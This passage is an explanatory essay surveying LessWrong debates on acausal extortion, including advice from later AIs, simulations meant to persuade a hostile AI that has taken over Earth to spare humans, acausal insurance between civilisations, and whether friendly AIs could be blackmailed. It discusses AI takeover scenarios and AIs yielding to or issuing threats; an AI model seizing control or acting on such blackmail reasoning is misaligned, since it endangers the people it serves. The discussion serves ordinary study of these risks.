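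### Help from later AIs

A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* accepts that extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but is "pretty worried about what happens after AI is developed", whether or not that AI shares human values. The commenter says the argument that protects humans would no longer apply then. The commenter is almost certainly Wei Dai, since the comment states an aim to "preserve and improve the collective philosophical competence of our civilization", the same words Dai (2018) used in *Beyond astronomical waste*.

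Dai's point is that an advanced AI might have the required knowledge even if no human does, and could tell a person which threats were real. The person would not have to understand the blackmailer, but they would have to know that the AI advising them was honest and good at predicting other AIs. If it was, and they paid only when it told them to, they would be a responsive payer.

This is less of a danger in Roko's scenario than in others. His AI wants help coming into existence, but by the time anyone has an adviser that can predict a superintelligence, the superintelligence will probably be about to arrive anyway, and one person's savings would make little difference to it. Blackmailers who want something else, such as a share of what humanity owns, would still have plenty to gain, and they might target the adviser itself.

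A sceptic on LessWrong doubts that even an AI could be blackmailed from another universe. He imagines an AI on Earth called TOM and a superintelligence in another universe called EGBERT, which runs a trillion simulations of TOM. TOM is supposed to obey EGBERT in case it is one of the simulations. The sceptic asks how TOM could know that EGBERT exists or what it wants, and why TOM should obey it instead of EGBERT-2, which has also made a trillion copies of TOM but wants something different. He complains that nobody had answered these questions coherently more than 14 years after Roko's post. The same missing knowledge makes the alien harmless to humans, and greater intelligence would not obviously supply it, because TOM cannot observe other universes. But the sceptic concedes that if the simulations really did outnumber the original, TOM would be right to take this into account.

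In 2024 LessWrong users debated whether humanity's descendants could use the same trick to save people. A hostile AI might take over the Earth in some branches of the multiverse, while in others humanity survives and becomes powerful. The survivors could simulate hostile AIs that have just taken over, and reward the ones that spare their humans. A hostile AI that couldn't tell whether it was in a simulation might then spare the real humans too. In one example, an AI in a simulation gets ten real planets for giving up one simulated planet, while an AI in the real world loses the planet it gives up and gets nothing back. An AI that thinks it has an even chance of being in a simulation would gain 4.5 planets on average by giving one up.

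Soares replied that the AI would think it was more likely to be real than simulated, because the survivors don't know exactly which hostile AIs arise in reality and have to spread their simulations over many possible ones. If their uncertainty amounts to *N* bits, any particular AI should consider itself about 2<sup>*N*</sup> times as likely to be real as simulated. An offer of ten planets for one is then attractive only if *N* is below about 3.3, unless the survivors run an enormous number of simulations. His opponent answered that the simulated AIs don't have to resemble the real ones, as long as neither kind can tell which it is. Another commenter, who agreed with Soares, thought that an AI with good enough starting assumptions could tell, by working out whether reality would produce an AI like it.

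They also discussed a version without simulations, in which civilisations insure one another. Each one that survives gives a millionth of its resources to hostile AIs elsewhere in exchange for sparing their victims. In Soares's summary, if only one civilisation in a thousand survives and the AIs demand a thousand times a fair amount, doomed civilisations still get about a trillionth of the universe. He doubted that the insurance would amount to much, partly because civilisations might tend to fail for the same reasons, and partly because the AIs would have better offers. Another participant was more hopeful, and put humanity's chance of surviving through such insurance at about 30% if a hostile AI took over and there was no way to survive that took fewer resources.

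The same participant said that present-day humans could not make these deals, because they are unable to make their decisions depend on those of distant aliens. Humanity's successor, probably a friendly AI, would have to make the deals on humanity's behalf. So even someone who expects acausal deals to save people accepts something close to the infeasibility claim for people now, but expects it to stop mattering once a successor can negotiate for them.

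A successor that could make such deals might also receive threats. One of Armstrong's commenters pointed out that a friendly AI could be vulnerable to threats to torture simulated people, because it cares about people, while an AI that only wants paperclips would not mind. Somebody suggested threatening to melt that AI's paperclips instead. Another commenter answered that a wise AI of either kind would ignore threats and listen to offers.

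That depends on the AI being wise. *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Dai by the research organisation Forethought, discusses whether AIs' philosophical and strategic competence will lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. An AI with that gap could be good enough at predicting other AIs to recognise a real threat, but too poor at decision theory to see why it should have made itself refuse blackmail. It would then have exposed itself, and perhaps the people it was acting for, to blackmail that neither could have suffered alone. Such mistakes might be hard to correct because, as *Beyond Astronomical Waste* points out, no experiment seems able to settle questions about influencing other universes.

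### Whether inquiry could supply the knowledge

People might also acquire the missing knowledge by themselves. Yudkowsky had this in mind in 2010, when he warned readers not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them. He was unsure then whether he knew enough to expose himself, but by 2014 he had concluded that nobody did. If that conclusion was right, his readers had been in no danger in 2010, and the warning was useful only as a precaution in case someone learned more.

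People who rely on ignorance for protection can't stop just short of the dangerous knowledge, because they don't know where it begins and would discover the danger only by finding it. Yudkowsky's solution was for experts to keep quiet about such ideas. He reluctantly broke this rule in the 2014 comment, although naming the obstacle might help somebody get round it. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* is an attempt to get round it, and LessWrong's readers at one point voted its score down to −8. The attempt failed because its three steps would convince people whether or not an AI would punish them, but a later attempt could avoid that mistake.

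Researchers can hardly avoid the subject, because making AI safe requires much of the same knowledge that someone who gives in to credible threats would need. They want to predict whether an AI will keep its word when nobody can enforce it, and a reliable method for this would work on threats as well as promises. Yudkowsky himself co-wrote the 2014 paper on programs that prove things about each other. The knowledge would endanger only people prepared to give in, because someone committed to refusing would give no AI a reason to carry out a threat, even after learning exactly which AIs would follow through.

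The 2010 warning also frightens people who have already thought about the subject, because it doesn't specify how much detail is too much. One reader of *Worrying less about acausal extortion* had been thinking about the subject for about ten months and worried mainly about whether this thinking had been too detailed. The reader reported having thought about the general characteristics of an AI, an alien or a human. The infeasibility claim is more reassuring in this case, because it implies that no amount of this kind of thinking would make someone vulnerable.

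Raemon argues that if acausal trade is risky, distressed readers should stop thinking about it because doing so is dangerous, and if it isn't, worrying about it is mostly a waste of time. This leaves out Dai's concern that somebody will eventually have to understand the subject well enough to build AIs that handle it properly. Raemon replied that someone who is currently frightened is unlikely to be the right person for the job, and compared the urge to work on it to wanting to text an ex at two in the morning. The advice in the post is to stop looking for a complete explanation, which rarely calms anyone for long, and to sleep, exercise and spend time with friends. For worry that persists, Raemon recommends seeing a therapist or psychiatrist, and one commenter adds that the therapist doesn't need to understand acausal trade.
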